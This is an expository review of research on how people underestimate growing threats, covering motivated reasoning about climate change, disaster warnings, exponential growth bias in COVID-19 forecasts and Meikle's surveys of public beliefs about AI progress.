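Druckman and McGrath conclude that motivated reasoning is difficult to identify, not that it is rare. Trust in scientists can itself be motivated, if a person starts to distrust them because of what they concluded. Reversing the conclusion partly tests for this, as the company's report of failure did with Eva and Dan.

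A more direct method is to change people's goals. In a 2014 study, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook had participants read about a 2007 American energy law meant to help the climate. They told some participants that Democrats endorsed the law, told others that Republicans did, and didn't mention endorsements to the rest. To change their goals, the researchers told some participants that they would have to justify their party affiliation, and others that they would have to justify their position on the law.

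People who expected to justify their position on the law ignored the endorsements. The rest supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. They also spent longer on the information when the other party had endorsed the law, which suggests they were looking for faults.

This is better evidence of motive than a difference between parties, but it has gaps. Being told to justify their party affiliation may have led some people to cheer for their side without believing what they said. A party's endorsement is also a useful clue to what a law contains, and people who expect to defend their position may read the law more carefully and need that clue less. The instruction could therefore have reduced their reliance on a shortcut rather than their motivated reasoning.

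In a 2020 experiment, Bayes, Druckman and two colleagues induced different motives in participants. Bayes and colleagues cite it in the 2026 review as evidence that both the wish to agree with one's group and the wish to be accurate affect opinions about climate change, and that messages seldom backfire. They treat party loyalty as an established cause of the division, a stronger position than Druckman took with McGrath. But much of their evidence comes from comparing Republicans with Democrats, and they call for more direct tests of which motives people have in a given situation.

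One of its examples makes it less plausible that people are merely cheering for their side when they answer surveys. Researchers used smartphone location data to see who left home after an evacuation advisory for a hurricane in Florida in 2017. Residents of Republican-leaning precincts were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to leave than residents of Democratic-leaning ones, a gap that did not appear in earlier hurricanes. People are unlikely to stay in a hurricane's path just to cheer for their side, though they may have stayed out of distrust.

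### A $20 reason to doubt

In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, the Bonn economists Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) tried to create a motive for doubting climate change. They reasoned that people who harm the climate for their own benefit need an excuse, and that doubting climate change is a convenient one. They published the work as a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted their plan before they collected any data. A disappointing result therefore could not stop publication, and the researchers could not change their hypotheses to fit what they found.

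Researchers recruited 4,000 American adults who matched the population in age, sex, income, region and education, and randomly assigned them to five groups of about 800. In the first group, each person could leave a $20 donation with an organisation that fights climate change or take the money. Afterwards, they were unexpectedly asked to guess how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that human activity is the main cause of global warming, and could earn up to $4 for accuracy. The second group answered the same question, but could only divide the $20 between two climate organisations, so they had no selfish act to excuse.

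About 41% of the first group took the money. If those who took it had then excused themselves by doubting the science, the first group should have guessed that there were more doubting scientists than the second group did. It guessed fewer, 33.3 against 35.6. The difference of 2.2 points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 5.3 points lower to 0.8 points higher).

The third and fourth groups faced the same two kinds of donation decision and then chose between two short videos. One followed the science, and the other played down the human role in climate change. Among people who could take the money, 49.7% chose the slanted video, compared with 51.5% of those who could not. The fifth group could also take the money but knew about the videos before deciding, so they could plan their excuse. About 44% took it, compared with about 41% of those who did not know. None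 of these differences was significant. The researchers also found no support for their expectation that poorer participants, for whom $20 matters more, would distort their beliefs more.

Stoetzer and Zimmermann checked some of the ways their design could have missed a bias. The questions picked up real differences of opinion. Republicans in the second group guessed 13 points more doubting scientists than Democrats did, and 60% of Republicans in the fourth group chose the slanted video, compared with 39% of Democrats. But most people in the first group left the donation alone, and some of them may have felt more committed to the climate as a result. That would lower the group's average guess and could hide a bias among the people who took the money. An unplanned analysis gave this some support, since the drop was concentrated among people who already guessed low numbers.

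The confidence interval allows an average increase of at most 0.8 points across the group. If the people who left the donation were unaffected, the increase came from the other 41%, whose guesses rose by at most about 2 points. Both groups shared a much larger error, because participants thought that about a third of climate scientists doubt a conclusion that almost none of them doubt.

The motive was weak, though. The researchers paid out for only one participant in ten, and in the first two groups they then picked either the donation or the guess at random. Taking the $20 was therefore worth about a dollar on average, so participants may have had little guilt to excuse. The second group also had motives for doubt. A person who drives a large car every day has a reason to doubt climate change whichever group they are in, and comparing the groups would not detect it.

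Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest two explanations for their result. Motivated reasoning may matter little here because many people consider it acceptable to harm the climate and need no excuse, in which case straightforward information might correct their beliefs. Or a different motive may dominate, and some people on the political right may deny climate change because doing so is part of their identity. In the University of Bonn's *Why Are People Climate Change Deniers?* (2024), Zimmermann said that the data contained some indications of the second explanation.

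Those indications are differences between parties, and the experiment did not change anyone's party. Stoetzer and Zimmermann say that most earlier research on party identity cannot separate motive from other causes because researchers cannot easily assign people to parties, and the same objection applies to their own suggestion. Their result doesn't contradict Campbell and Kay's, since someone can dislike a carbon tax without feeling guilty about a donation.

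Three experiments in Groenendyk and Krupnikov's *What Motivates Reasoning?* (2021) offer some support for a political motive. Labelling information "political" made people want to argue against it and drove their opinions apart. Without the label, the experiments found no such motive. People may therefore reason defensively about a subject only once it feels like a contest between sides.

### How warming stops seeming unusual

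None of this explains why a person with no stake in the argument might fail to notice that the climate is changing. Bayes and colleagues found that extreme weather usually draws people's attention only briefly. Discussion of climate change on Twitter rose by 80% in regions hit by major hurricanes, then faded quickly. People's expectations also affect how they interpret their experience. In rural Bangladesh, households that believed droughts had become more frequent overestimated how many had occurred. Nobody wants more droughts, so expectation is a more likely cause of that error than desire.

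Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly people get used to unusual temperatures. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. They compared those counts with local temperatures from that week, the previous 15 years, and a reference period from 1981 to 1990.

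People commented more on weather that was unusual for the place and season, but after about five years of unusually cold weeks, such weeks no longer drew extra comment. The effect seemed to fade even faster for unusual heat, though that estimate was less precise. People appeared to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

People had become used to extreme temperatures without finding them any more pleasant. Tweets that did not mention the weather were more negative in tone during these extremes, and remained so after five to ten years of exposure.

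Suppose a town warms by 0.05°C a year, and residents compare each year with the average of the years from two to eight years earlier. That average equals the town's temperature about five years ago, so every year feels 0.25°C warmer than normal. After 40 years the town is 2°C warmer, but residents still notice only 0.25°C. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to projections of American temperatures under high emissions and found that about a quarter of the years in this century would seem cooler than expected.

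The Twitter study didn't measure what users believed about climate change. As Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* notes, people's beliefs also depend on other things, including their politics. Someone can stop remarking on the heat and still believe scientists who say the climate is warming.

The way climate data is presented also affects people's judgments. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) showed people a town's climate history as either a chart of temperatures or a chart of whether its lake froze each winter, with trends of matched strength. In experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, so about 66% of the people who saw the lake chart gave a higher rating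 than the average person who saw temperatures.

According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, a post about the research, people who saw only the lake chart also thought the temperature had risen more. The researchers got similar results with real lake and temperature records. A rising line can look gradual, whereas a lake that no longer freezes seems to mark a definite break.

People's wishes did not affect which chart they saw, so the difference between the groups came from the display. That doesn't prove that the temperature chart misled people, because there is no exact answer to how much climate change has affected a town. The lake chart may have made the change look more abrupt than it was.

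### What carries over to forecasts of AI

There is no scientific consensus about what AI will do in ten years, so a person who doubts a dramatic forecast may have the better argument. But many AI forecasts, like forecasts of solar panel prices, can be checked within a few years. Nobody can yet check a forecast for the whole century.

Party identity probably carries over least to AI forecasts. Whether a system will pass a given exam has no obvious Republican or Democratic answer, and Groenendyk and Krupnikov's results suggest that people argue less defensively when a subject doesn't feel political. That could change if parties take sides on AI. Professional identity might have a similar effect. A translator whose colleagues all dismiss machine translation could suffer socially for disagreeing, much like Kahan's refinery worker.

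Solution aversion could apply more directly. People who oppose regulating AI may be slower to believe that it is dangerous, and people who want to ban it may be quicker. Researchers could test this by attaching different policies to the same forecast, preferably with several hundred people on each side and payment for accuracy. They would also need to keep the forecast's author the same, so that the policy did not change how much readers trusted the forecast.

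Kahan's result is a reason not to assume that experts are unbiased, although he measured general knowledge of science, not climate expertise. Someone who knows a lot about AI can find better objections to an unwelcome benchmark result than a beginner can. Many of those objections will also be correct, so it is still hard to tell whether an expert objects because they dislike the result or because they distrust the evidence.

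The shifting-baseline effect applies only partly to AI, because people who compare the present with five years ago are much more likely to miss steady warming than compounding growth. If the length of task that an AI system can complete doubles every six months, it grows about a thousandfold in five years, which anyone making that comparison would notice.

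## Epidemics and disasters: how people and experts judged growing threats

Researchers can't randomly expose people to disasters, so most research on how people judge real dangers relies on observation. Sociologists have studied people who received evacuation warnings. During the COVID-19 pandemic, psychologists collected forecasts of the pandemic, which started small and grew, like climate change and AI. Because it developed over weeks instead of decades, they could soon compare the forecasts with what happened.

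### What people do when they hear a warning

In *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, Mileti and Peek (2000) reviewed research on floods, earthquakes, tornadoes, explosions and toxic chemicals, and concluded that people respond to warnings about all these hazards in much the same way. They hear the warning, work out what it means, decide whether to believe it, ask whether it applies to them, choose what to do, and do it. They repeat these steps whenever new information arrives, and a warning can fail at any step. For example, a noisy air conditioner can drown out a siren, and a 50% chance of disaster sounds almost certain to some people and fairly unlikely to others.

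Most people also look for confirmation before they act. The sociologist Thomas Drabek reported in 2001 that most people asked to evacuate checked with four or more sources before deciding. Researchers call this "milling". The term goes back to Turner and Killian's work on collective behaviour, according to PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk.

Milling takes time, and people who take too long can die. Normalcy bias is one explanation for the delay. In a 1986 book reviewing disaster research, Drabek wrote that people first respond to a warning with disbelief. In 1994, Omer and Alon used "normalcy bias" to mean underestimating how likely a disaster is or how much disruption it would cause. Popular writers have since applied the term to events ranging from hurricanes to market crashes, and they often repeat the claim that about 80% of people show it in a disaster. That figure means little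 without a way to tell the bias from sensible checking.

Suppose that only one in five flood warnings in a town is followed by a flood. A family that receives one phones a neighbour by the river, who would see water on the road 90% of the time if a flood were coming and 10% of the time if not. If the neighbour sees water, the chance of a flood rises from 20% to 69%, and if not, it falls to 3%, so the call is well worth ten minutes. A family with normalcy bias might make the same call, but would stay at home even after hearing about the water. Similarly, someone who first takes an earthquake for heavy traffic has made a reasonable guess, because most rumbles are traffic. A delay alone doesn't show that people are biased, so researchers also have to check whether they change their minds when the evidence improves.

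*Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) came close to testing whether people mill, or search for confirmation of a warning, because they lack information or because they cannot imagine a disaster. The researchers showed people warning messages with different amounts of information, and longer messages made people less inclined to mill. That suggests people mill largely because they lack information, since a longer message would do little to stop someone who simply could not imagine a disaster. However, the researchers measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do in an emergency.

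People also sometimes overreact. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, more than ten times as many people left as officials had advised to leave, and 83% of those who left cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason. That is hard to reconcile with Quarantelli's report that people read vague warnings as hopefully as they can. Perhaps people respond differently to vague information about radiation, which they can't see, than to vague information about a river they have lived beside for years.

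Mount St. Helens is the case in Mileti and Peek's review that comes closest to a slow change. After the volcano first became active, most people in the area checked the radio four or more times a day for weeks. They did not quickly get used to the danger and stop paying attention, but a few weeks is short compared with the years a technology takes to develop.

### Misreading the spread of COVID-19

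In an epidemic, people can know the number of cases and still misjudge the danger, because they don't see how fast the number will grow. In March 2020, known infections in the United States rose from a few dozen to 200,000. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of that month.

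In the first study, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line and underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They guessed too many cases for the first three days and too few for the last two.

Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues suggest they were following President Trump, who had played down the virus. But conservatives also overestimated the early numbers more than liberals did, which is odd if they wanted the epidemic to be small. A less political explanation is that people who had not followed the news closely had a rough idea of the total and gave similar numbers for every day. The experiment cannot rule this out, because people's answers depended on what they remembered or had heard as well as on how they reasoned.

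In the second experiment, half the participants read a short message explaining that many people wrongly think cases grow at a steady pace, when in fact they were doubling every three days. These participants' guesses curved upwards more, and they were more supportive of social distancing. But the message also told them the doubling time, which the other group didn't know, so it may have worked by informing them rather than by correcting their reasoning.

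The third experiment removed that problem by telling everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. Participants then forecast the number 15 days ahead. One group answered directly, while the other worked in five steps of three days, each matching one doubling. Someone starting at 50,000 cases, for example, would write down 100,000, 200,000, 400,000, 800,000 and 1.6 million.

The group that worked in steps gave final estimates 173% higher. They also showed more support for social distancing and a lockdown, and a statistical analysis suggested that their higher estimates were the reason.

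Both groups had the same information, and random assignment made their wishes similar on average, so the gap came from how they did the calculation. This is good evidence that people can underestimate a growing threat without any motive. It doesn't prove that the higher estimates were better forecasts, because epidemics stop doubling when people stay at home.

Underestimating growth and underestimating the benefit of slowing it seem to be partly separate mistakes, so even people who forecast growth well may misjudge what slowing it would achieve. In an experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants estimated the number of cases under fast growth, the number under slow growth, and the number that slowing the growth would prevent. The last answer should equal the difference between the other two. Among participants who answered the prevention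 question first, 66% of those who saw growth rates and 76% of those who saw doubling times gave a smaller number of prevented cases than their other estimates implied.

### The flawed study behind the literature

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to treat compounding growth as closer to linear than it is. Much of the research on it builds on a 1975 study by Wagenaar and Sagaria, who asked people to continue series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which each number is about 2.7 times the one before. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in a law journal, restated the study's best-known result, that 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

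In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) argued that the increasingly cited study was seriously flawed. He presented the case as a reminder that even experienced, well-meaning researchers can underestimate exponential growth, and urged people to read studies critically before citing them.

In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers described people as using a constant growth factor that was too small. If the true factor is eᵇ, people use roughly e^(βb), with β usually below 0.2. In the series above, b is 1, so the true factor is 2.72, but a person with a β of 0.2 uses 1.22 and expects 148 to be followed by 181. Repeating the last increase of 93 would give 241, so on these figures people did much worse than if they had mistaken the curve for a straight line.

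Later research, including Levy and Tasoff's, found a smaller error, but people's estimates were still too low. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each looked at 20 charts during the pandemic and estimated how the curves would continue. Their estimates were far too low when the chart had a linear scale, especially when the epidemic was well advanced. They were close to the correct values when the chart had a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications.

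How researchers presented the numbers mattered in the older work too. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a paper from the 1970s, people made considerably smaller errors when the series fell instead of rising, and about a quarter of those working with numbers gave statistically correct answers. Wagenaar and Sagaria's result is therefore best treated as a poor guide to the size of the bias, which varies with the wording, the scale of the chart and the length of the forecast.

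Using a calculator would remove some of the error. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer distinguish these arithmetic errors from conceptual ones, which a calculator doesn't fix because people don't understand how the quantity grows or find the task too complex. Participants in their paid experiment strongly overestimated their own accuracy. People who are confident in a wrong answer are unlikely to use a calculator or split the forecast into steps unless somebody suggests it.

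Evidence on epidemics in particular is still limited. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a systematic review, reports 11 eligible studies as of February 2022.

### Forecasting a national epidemic

People in these experiments extended a curve, but forecasting a real epidemic also means guessing how governments and the public will respond. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 other British adults in April 2020. The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and a virologist. Everyone estimated four numbers for the end of the year and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

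The researchers then compared the answers with the official count of deaths and with estimates of infections and death rates.

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts whose range contained the outcome | Laypeople whose range contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
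| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

If people had judged their own uncertainty correctly, about 75% of their ranges would have contained the outcome. For UK deaths, the outcome fell outside 64% of the experts' ranges and 90% of the laypeople's. Out of four ranges, three should have contained the outcome, but on average only 1.8 of an expert's and 0.5 of a layperson's did. Laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test did only slightly better than the rest, averaging 0.7.

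Laypeople underestimated how many people the virus would infect by a factor of about 25, but they overestimated how deadly it was, by a factor of about 11 for the world and more than three for the UK. People who wanted to believe that the epidemic would be mild should have underestimated both numbers. Exponential growth bias could explain the low estimates of infections, but not the high estimates of deadliness.

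Missing information explains both errors better. In April 2020, British testing found only a small share of infections, so anyone who relied on the published counts would have thought the virus rarer and deadlier than it was. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts estimated the death rates well because they knew of early estimates that laypeople had not seen.

The survey has some weaknesses. Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, and participants had little incentive to be accurate. Participants gave a single number before a range, which tends to make ranges narrower. The four questions were also closely related, since a person who expected few infections would expect few deaths. Deaths by December depended on political decisions that nobody could know in April, although that was a reason to give wider ranges.

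Germans made similar errors. Recchia and colleagues describe a mid-March 2020 survey that asked them to predict how many people in the country would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The death toll passed the median prediction only 16 days after the survey.

American infectious disease modellers made errors in their short-term forecasts of COVID-19. McAndrew and Reich surveyed them 13 times between February and May 2020 for *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). In mid-March, 18 modellers predicted how many cases would be reported for 29 March. Their combined forecast gave an 80% chance that the number would be between 10,500 and 81,500. The actual number was 139,061, which exceeded the highest estimates of 15 of the 18 modellers. But their forecast for deaths in all of 2020, between 195,000 and 1.2 million, contained the eventual number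 of 379,705.

Exponential growth bias would produce the opposite pattern, with good forecasts for the next period and bad ones for the distant future. The modellers were also willing to predict a catastrophe. They may have been wrong about reported cases because testing was expanding quickly that month, which added to the rise caused by the spread of the virus.

Experts can also be too pessimistic. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, only 37% of published predictions were within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven best-case predictions were still higher than the actual toll. A general reluctance to believe in disaster would not produce forecasts like these. In both epidemics, experts mostly underestimated their own uncertainty, whether their forecasts were too high or too low.

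Expertise helped when it brought relevant knowledge. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, found that respondents underestimated the scale and duration of the pandemic, but health workers came closer than others. But Hutcherson (2023) found that scientists and laypeople made similar and largely inaccurate predictions, and that neither training nor expertise in the subject was associated with greater accuracy. General forecasting skill may matter too. Recchia and colleagues note that a group of practised forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus seems to have beaten infectious-disease modellers on several questions about COVID-19.

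### Optimism about one's own risk

People can forecast the size of an epidemic correctly and still expect to avoid it themselves. Psychologists call this unrealistic optimism, and usually measure it by asking people to rate their own risk and other people's. In *When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse*, about 1,020 participants rated their own likelihood of catching COVID-19 at 32.6 on average and that of their peers at 42.1. The gap was wider for passing the virus on, at 36.9 against 52.2.

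An average group of people can't be at lower risk than its peers, so someone must have been wrong. The survey doesn't show who, or whether wishful thinking was the cause. Some participants may have been more careful than the people they had in mind. People also know about all their own precautions but see only some of those that others take, so they could honestly conclude that they are at lower risk.

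The same participants gave nearly identical answers about the risk of dying after infection, 11.3 for themselves and 11.4 for their peers. If a wish to be safe had lowered their estimates, one would expect it to lower them most for the outcome they feared most. They more likely thought their own behaviour protected them from infection, and knew that it would do little for them afterwards. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive.

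### Three explanations for one low estimate

People often confuse poor arithmetic, optimism about oneself and trust that normal life will continue, because all three can lead someone to underestimate a growing threat. *Does the Coronavirus Epidemic Take Advantage of Human Optimism Bias?* cites surveys from February 2020 in which a large majority of people in France, Italy, the UK and Switzerland put their risk of catching the virus at around 1%. In another survey, 75% of French respondents were still shaking hands and 91% were still kissing their loved ones. Epidemiologists had already warned that between 40% and 70% of the world's population could become infected within the year.

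A person who answered 1% may have seen few cases nearby and expected the number to grow slowly. They may have expected a large epidemic but thought they would avoid infection. Or they may never have seriously considered that a disease could close the schools and shops in their town, because nothing like that had happened in their lifetime. They also may not have been very wrong. The European surveys described in *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?* asked about the risk "in the coming weeks", and a low number for the next few weeks is compatible with a high one for the whole year.

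The three explanations are supported by different kinds of evidence. Poor arithmetic has experimental support, because researchers randomly assigned people to work in steps or to answer directly, and the two groups gave different answers. Optimism about oneself appears in many surveys, but those surveys compare two ratings by the same person and don't vary what the person wants. Engelmann and colleagues did vary what people wanted, using electric shocks and losses of money, but they tested how people recognise patterns, not how they estimate the risk of disease.

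The evidence that people trust normal life to continue when a disaster threatens comes mostly from observation, often from what people recalled afterward. Researchers know that people delay acting, but not how often this is because they can't imagine the disaster rather than because they are sensibly checking whether the threat is real.

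## Surveys and experiments on beliefs about automation and AI

Unlike the research on climate change and epidemics, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018) directly tested how people judge AI. Meikle, then a doctoral student in business at the University of Utah, suspected that people underestimate AI both because they are bad at estimating compounding growth and because they dislike where AI seems to be heading. His dissertation reports six studies of Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for money. He paid them between 10 and 30 cents each.

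### What people thought AI could do in 2017

In September 2017, he asked 213 people when they expected computers or robots to be able to do each of 12 tasks. They could also answer "never" or that machines had already done it. He considered four of the tasks already done and four clearly not done. For the other four, the answer depended on whether people would find the machine's work as good as a human's.

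| Task | Year done, by Meikle's count | Median answer | Share answering "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human in an image-matching contest | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional poker player | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |
| Translate as well as a human | Debatable | 2025 | 15% |
| Write computer programs comparable to a human's | Debatable | 2030 | 15% |
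| Write news articles that pass for a human's | Debatable | 2030 | 29% |
| Produce music that passes for a human's | Debatable | 2030 | 30% |
| Host a game show | Not done | 2030 | 26% |
| Organise a fundraiser | Not done | 2050 | 41% |
| Write a blockbuster screenplay | Not done | Never | 52% |
| Found a religion | Not done | Never | 73% |

More than half the participants thought each of the first four tasks was still in the future. Meikle attributes this to exponential growth bias, but nobody in this study had to calculate growth. Earlier that year, the program Libratus had beaten four professional poker players over 20 days. Someone who missed that news would give too late a date for poker, regardless of their arithmetic skills or their hopes about AI.

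Some of the dates are also doubtful. The evidence about cancer came from a television report on Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which had analysed the records of 1,000 cancer patients and picked the same treatments as their doctors in 99% of cases. Choosing a treatment for a known cancer is a different task from identifying the type of cancer, so the participants who answered 2030 may have been less wrong than they look in the table.

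In the second study, 388 people answered questions that researchers had earlier put to AI experts. The median participant gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2040, and a 90% chance by 2055, while the experts had said 2045 and 2075. Participants gave a 50% chance that a computer would be able to pass for a human in an hour of typed conversation by 2030, while the experts had said 2040.

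Meikle had predicted the opposite. If people doubted AI because they feared for their jobs, they should have expected a machine that could do most jobs to be far off, but they expected it sooner than the experts did. People who underrated current systems because they wanted machines to stay subordinate to humans would also be unlikely to expect them to master most professions within 23 years. Both results are better explained by people not having followed the news.

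The comparison is rough, though. The experts answered between 2009 and 2013, so the participants had seen several more years of progress. Only 170 of the 550 experts invited to answer the question about professions did so, and only 21 answered the one about conversation. The experts may also have predicted dates that were too late, so a person who expected something sooner than they did could still be wrong.

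### A dollar in the bank

The third study tested compounding on its own. Meikle asked 455 people to imagine that a bank gave them $1 to deposit and paid a fixed return every year. He showed them the first few balances and asked them to estimate, without a calculator or scratch paper, what they would have after 20 and 40 years. Each person saw one of six rates, from 10% to 500%.

At 10% annual growth, 61% of people guessed too low for 20 years and 79% for 40 years. At 50%, all 82 people guessed too low for 40 years. The correct answer in that case is about $11 million, and the reported errors imply a median guess of about $135. In Levy and Tasoff's model, that guess corresponds to an accuracy, α, of about 0.25, well below the median of 0.6 that they found.

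Meikle measured each error in dollars and concluded that people become less accurate at higher rates and over longer periods. Errors in dollars would grow this way even if everyone always guessed half the correct amount. But the errors also grew relative to the correct amount. At a 10% rate, the typical error was 55% of the correct amount after 20 years and 73% after 40. At a 50% rate, it was 99% after 20 years.

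People in the study badly underestimated compounding, but they were thinking about bank balances and knew the growth rate. People thinking about AI usually don't know a growth rate, and may not think of AI as growing at a rate at all. When they do know a rate, they can use a calculator, as Meikle acknowledges. The study shows only that exponential growth bias could lead people to underestimate AI.

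### Computers, humans and chimpanzees

To test whether disbelief was motivated, Meikle asked 802 people to commit to some assumptions before they saw what they implied. Half of them first chose one of six statements comparing the intelligence of humans and computers, which ranged from humans being a million times more intelligent to computers being a million times more intelligent. Then they chose how much more intelligent computers become each year, from 1% to 250%.

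The survey software calculated what these two answers implied for 50 years later. For example, someone who thought that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improved by 50% a year, read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants rated their agreement with the resulting statement from 1 to 7. The other half answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans, on the assumption that people care less about computers outdoing chimpanzees.

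Average agreement was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees, a statistically significant difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. Meikle had predicted a larger gap in this group. Looking at this group separately makes sense because someone who chose 1% would usually read that humans would still be far ahead, which is not much of a threat.

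This is the most inventive of the six studies, and participants can't easily object to assumptions they chose themselves. But they may have had reasons other than pride to doubt the result. Someone who thinks 50% a year describes recent progress fairly well but expects progress to slow should find it more plausible that computers will pass chimpanzees than that they will pass humans, because chimpanzees are easier to pass. Questioning one's guesses is also sensible when they lead to a number like 600,000.

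The two groups also judged different claims. People chose their own starting points, so someone who thought that computers were already ahead of chimpanzees would have seen a much larger multiple than someone who thought they were behind humans. Random assignment also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison within the subgroup, because people chose the growth rate after they had started thinking about either humans or chimpanzees. Those who chose high rates in one half may therefore have differed from those who did so in the other.

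Even at face value, the study shows that people in the human group accepted the idea of computers surpassing humans slightly less readily, not that they rejected it. Their average agreement was above the scale's midpoint of 4.

A better control might be a human ability that people don't mind machines surpassing. Meikle later remarked that he isn't bothered that a calculator can calculate faster than he can, but would be if it were collecting his salary. Researchers could ask one group about a skill that people are paid for and another group about an equally difficult skill that people are not paid for.

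### Adding a consequence to a forecast

In the fifth study, 639 people rated their agreement with four statements about the future. One group read plain forecasts, such as that by 2060 computers and robots would be capable of most tasks humans can complete today. A second group read the same forecasts with a pleasant consequence added, which for the robot forecast was that people would be free to pursue their passions. For the third group, the robot forecast ended with "thus creating mass unemployment". Before rating each statement, everyone wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if it came true.

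Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain forecasts, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones. Meikle concluded that people reject the unwelcome implications of technological progress. But "thus creating mass unemployment" is an extra claim, and people can doubt it even if mass unemployment wouldn't bother them. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that machines will be able to do most tasks by 2060, and a 60% chance of mass unemployment if they can, should give the whole statement a 30% chance, however she feels about unemployment.

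Like the unpleasant endings, the pleasant ones added a claim to the forecast, but they did not lower agreement. Wishful thinking could explain this, if people's hopes made up for their added doubts. The pleasant endings could also have been easier to believe. For example, one forecast was that only self-driving cars would be on the road by 2040. The pleasant version added that people would be able to sleep or watch films in their cars, which follows almost automatically. The unpleasant version added that the law would no longer allow people to drive.

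Campbell and Kay avoided this problem in their climate experiments by having everyone judge the same forecast. A researcher could do the same with AI by having people read about either unemployment or leisure, then asking everyone only how likely it is that machines will be able to do most tasks. Asking for a probability would be better than asking for agreement, since people may "disagree" with a statement about mass unemployment to show that they are against it.

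The sixth study tested whether disliking an outcome makes people worse at compounding. Meikle told 909 people that computers would affect 50,000 of America's 125 million jobs by 2018, and that the number would then rise each year by 50,000, by 10% or by 50%. Half read that computers would help humans with these jobs, and half read that computers would replace the humans. Everyone then rated a statement that this change would extend to essentially all jobs by a certain year, bringing either abundance or poverty.

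People agreed more with the pleasant version, in which computers help people with their jobs (4.09), than with the unpleasant one, in which computers replace them (3.48). But these are different events, and the first is much easier to believe. People also agreed less when growth was 50% a year (3.63) than when it was a steady 50,000 jobs a year (3.99), which Meikle counted as support for exponential growth bias. But the dates also differed. With steady growth, computers would reach all the jobs by the year 4516, and someone who did the arithmetic correctly might well find that more believable than the same thing happening within 40 years.

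The question also seems to contain a mistake. At 50% annual growth, 50,000 jobs in 2018 would become 125 million by 2038, but the question gave participants in that group the year 2055. They were therefore judging slower growth than the stated rate implied, which makes it harder to tell how much of their doubt came from misunderstanding compounding.

If dislike had made people worse at compounding, the gap between the pleasant and unpleasant versions should have widened with the growth rate, but there was no statistically significant widening (p = 0.28). Meikle thought that the study, with about 150 people in each of six groups, might have been too small to detect the effect, and still found the idea plausible. It may be, since Kunda's subjects chose the statistical rule that suited them. But this was the only study in the dissertation that tested for such an effect.

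Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024) reports two experiments with several hundred Americans, according to the University of Kansas, where Meikle now teaches. In *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024), the university says that participants underestimated AI because of exponential growth bias, and rejected unwelcome consequences even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves.

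The design sounds like that of the bank and chimpanzee studies. The university also quotes a question that isn't in the dissertation, about how positive people would feel if AI equalled human intelligence in 20 years, so the article may include newer data. Either way, its findings overlap too much with the dissertation's to count as independent confirmation.

The University of Kansas illustrates the bias with a penny doubled 64 times, which it says would be worth more than $184 billion. The correct amount is about $184 quadrillion, a million times more.

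### The same numbers with different labels

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, gave Germans a small table of numbers with one correct reading and changed only the labels. In one version, 348 people were satisfied with how an office handled their parking permit application and 98 were not. At another office, 202 were satisfied and 41 were not. The second office did better, with 83% of applicants satisfied, compared with 78% at the first, but a hurried reader may notice only that 348 is the biggest number.

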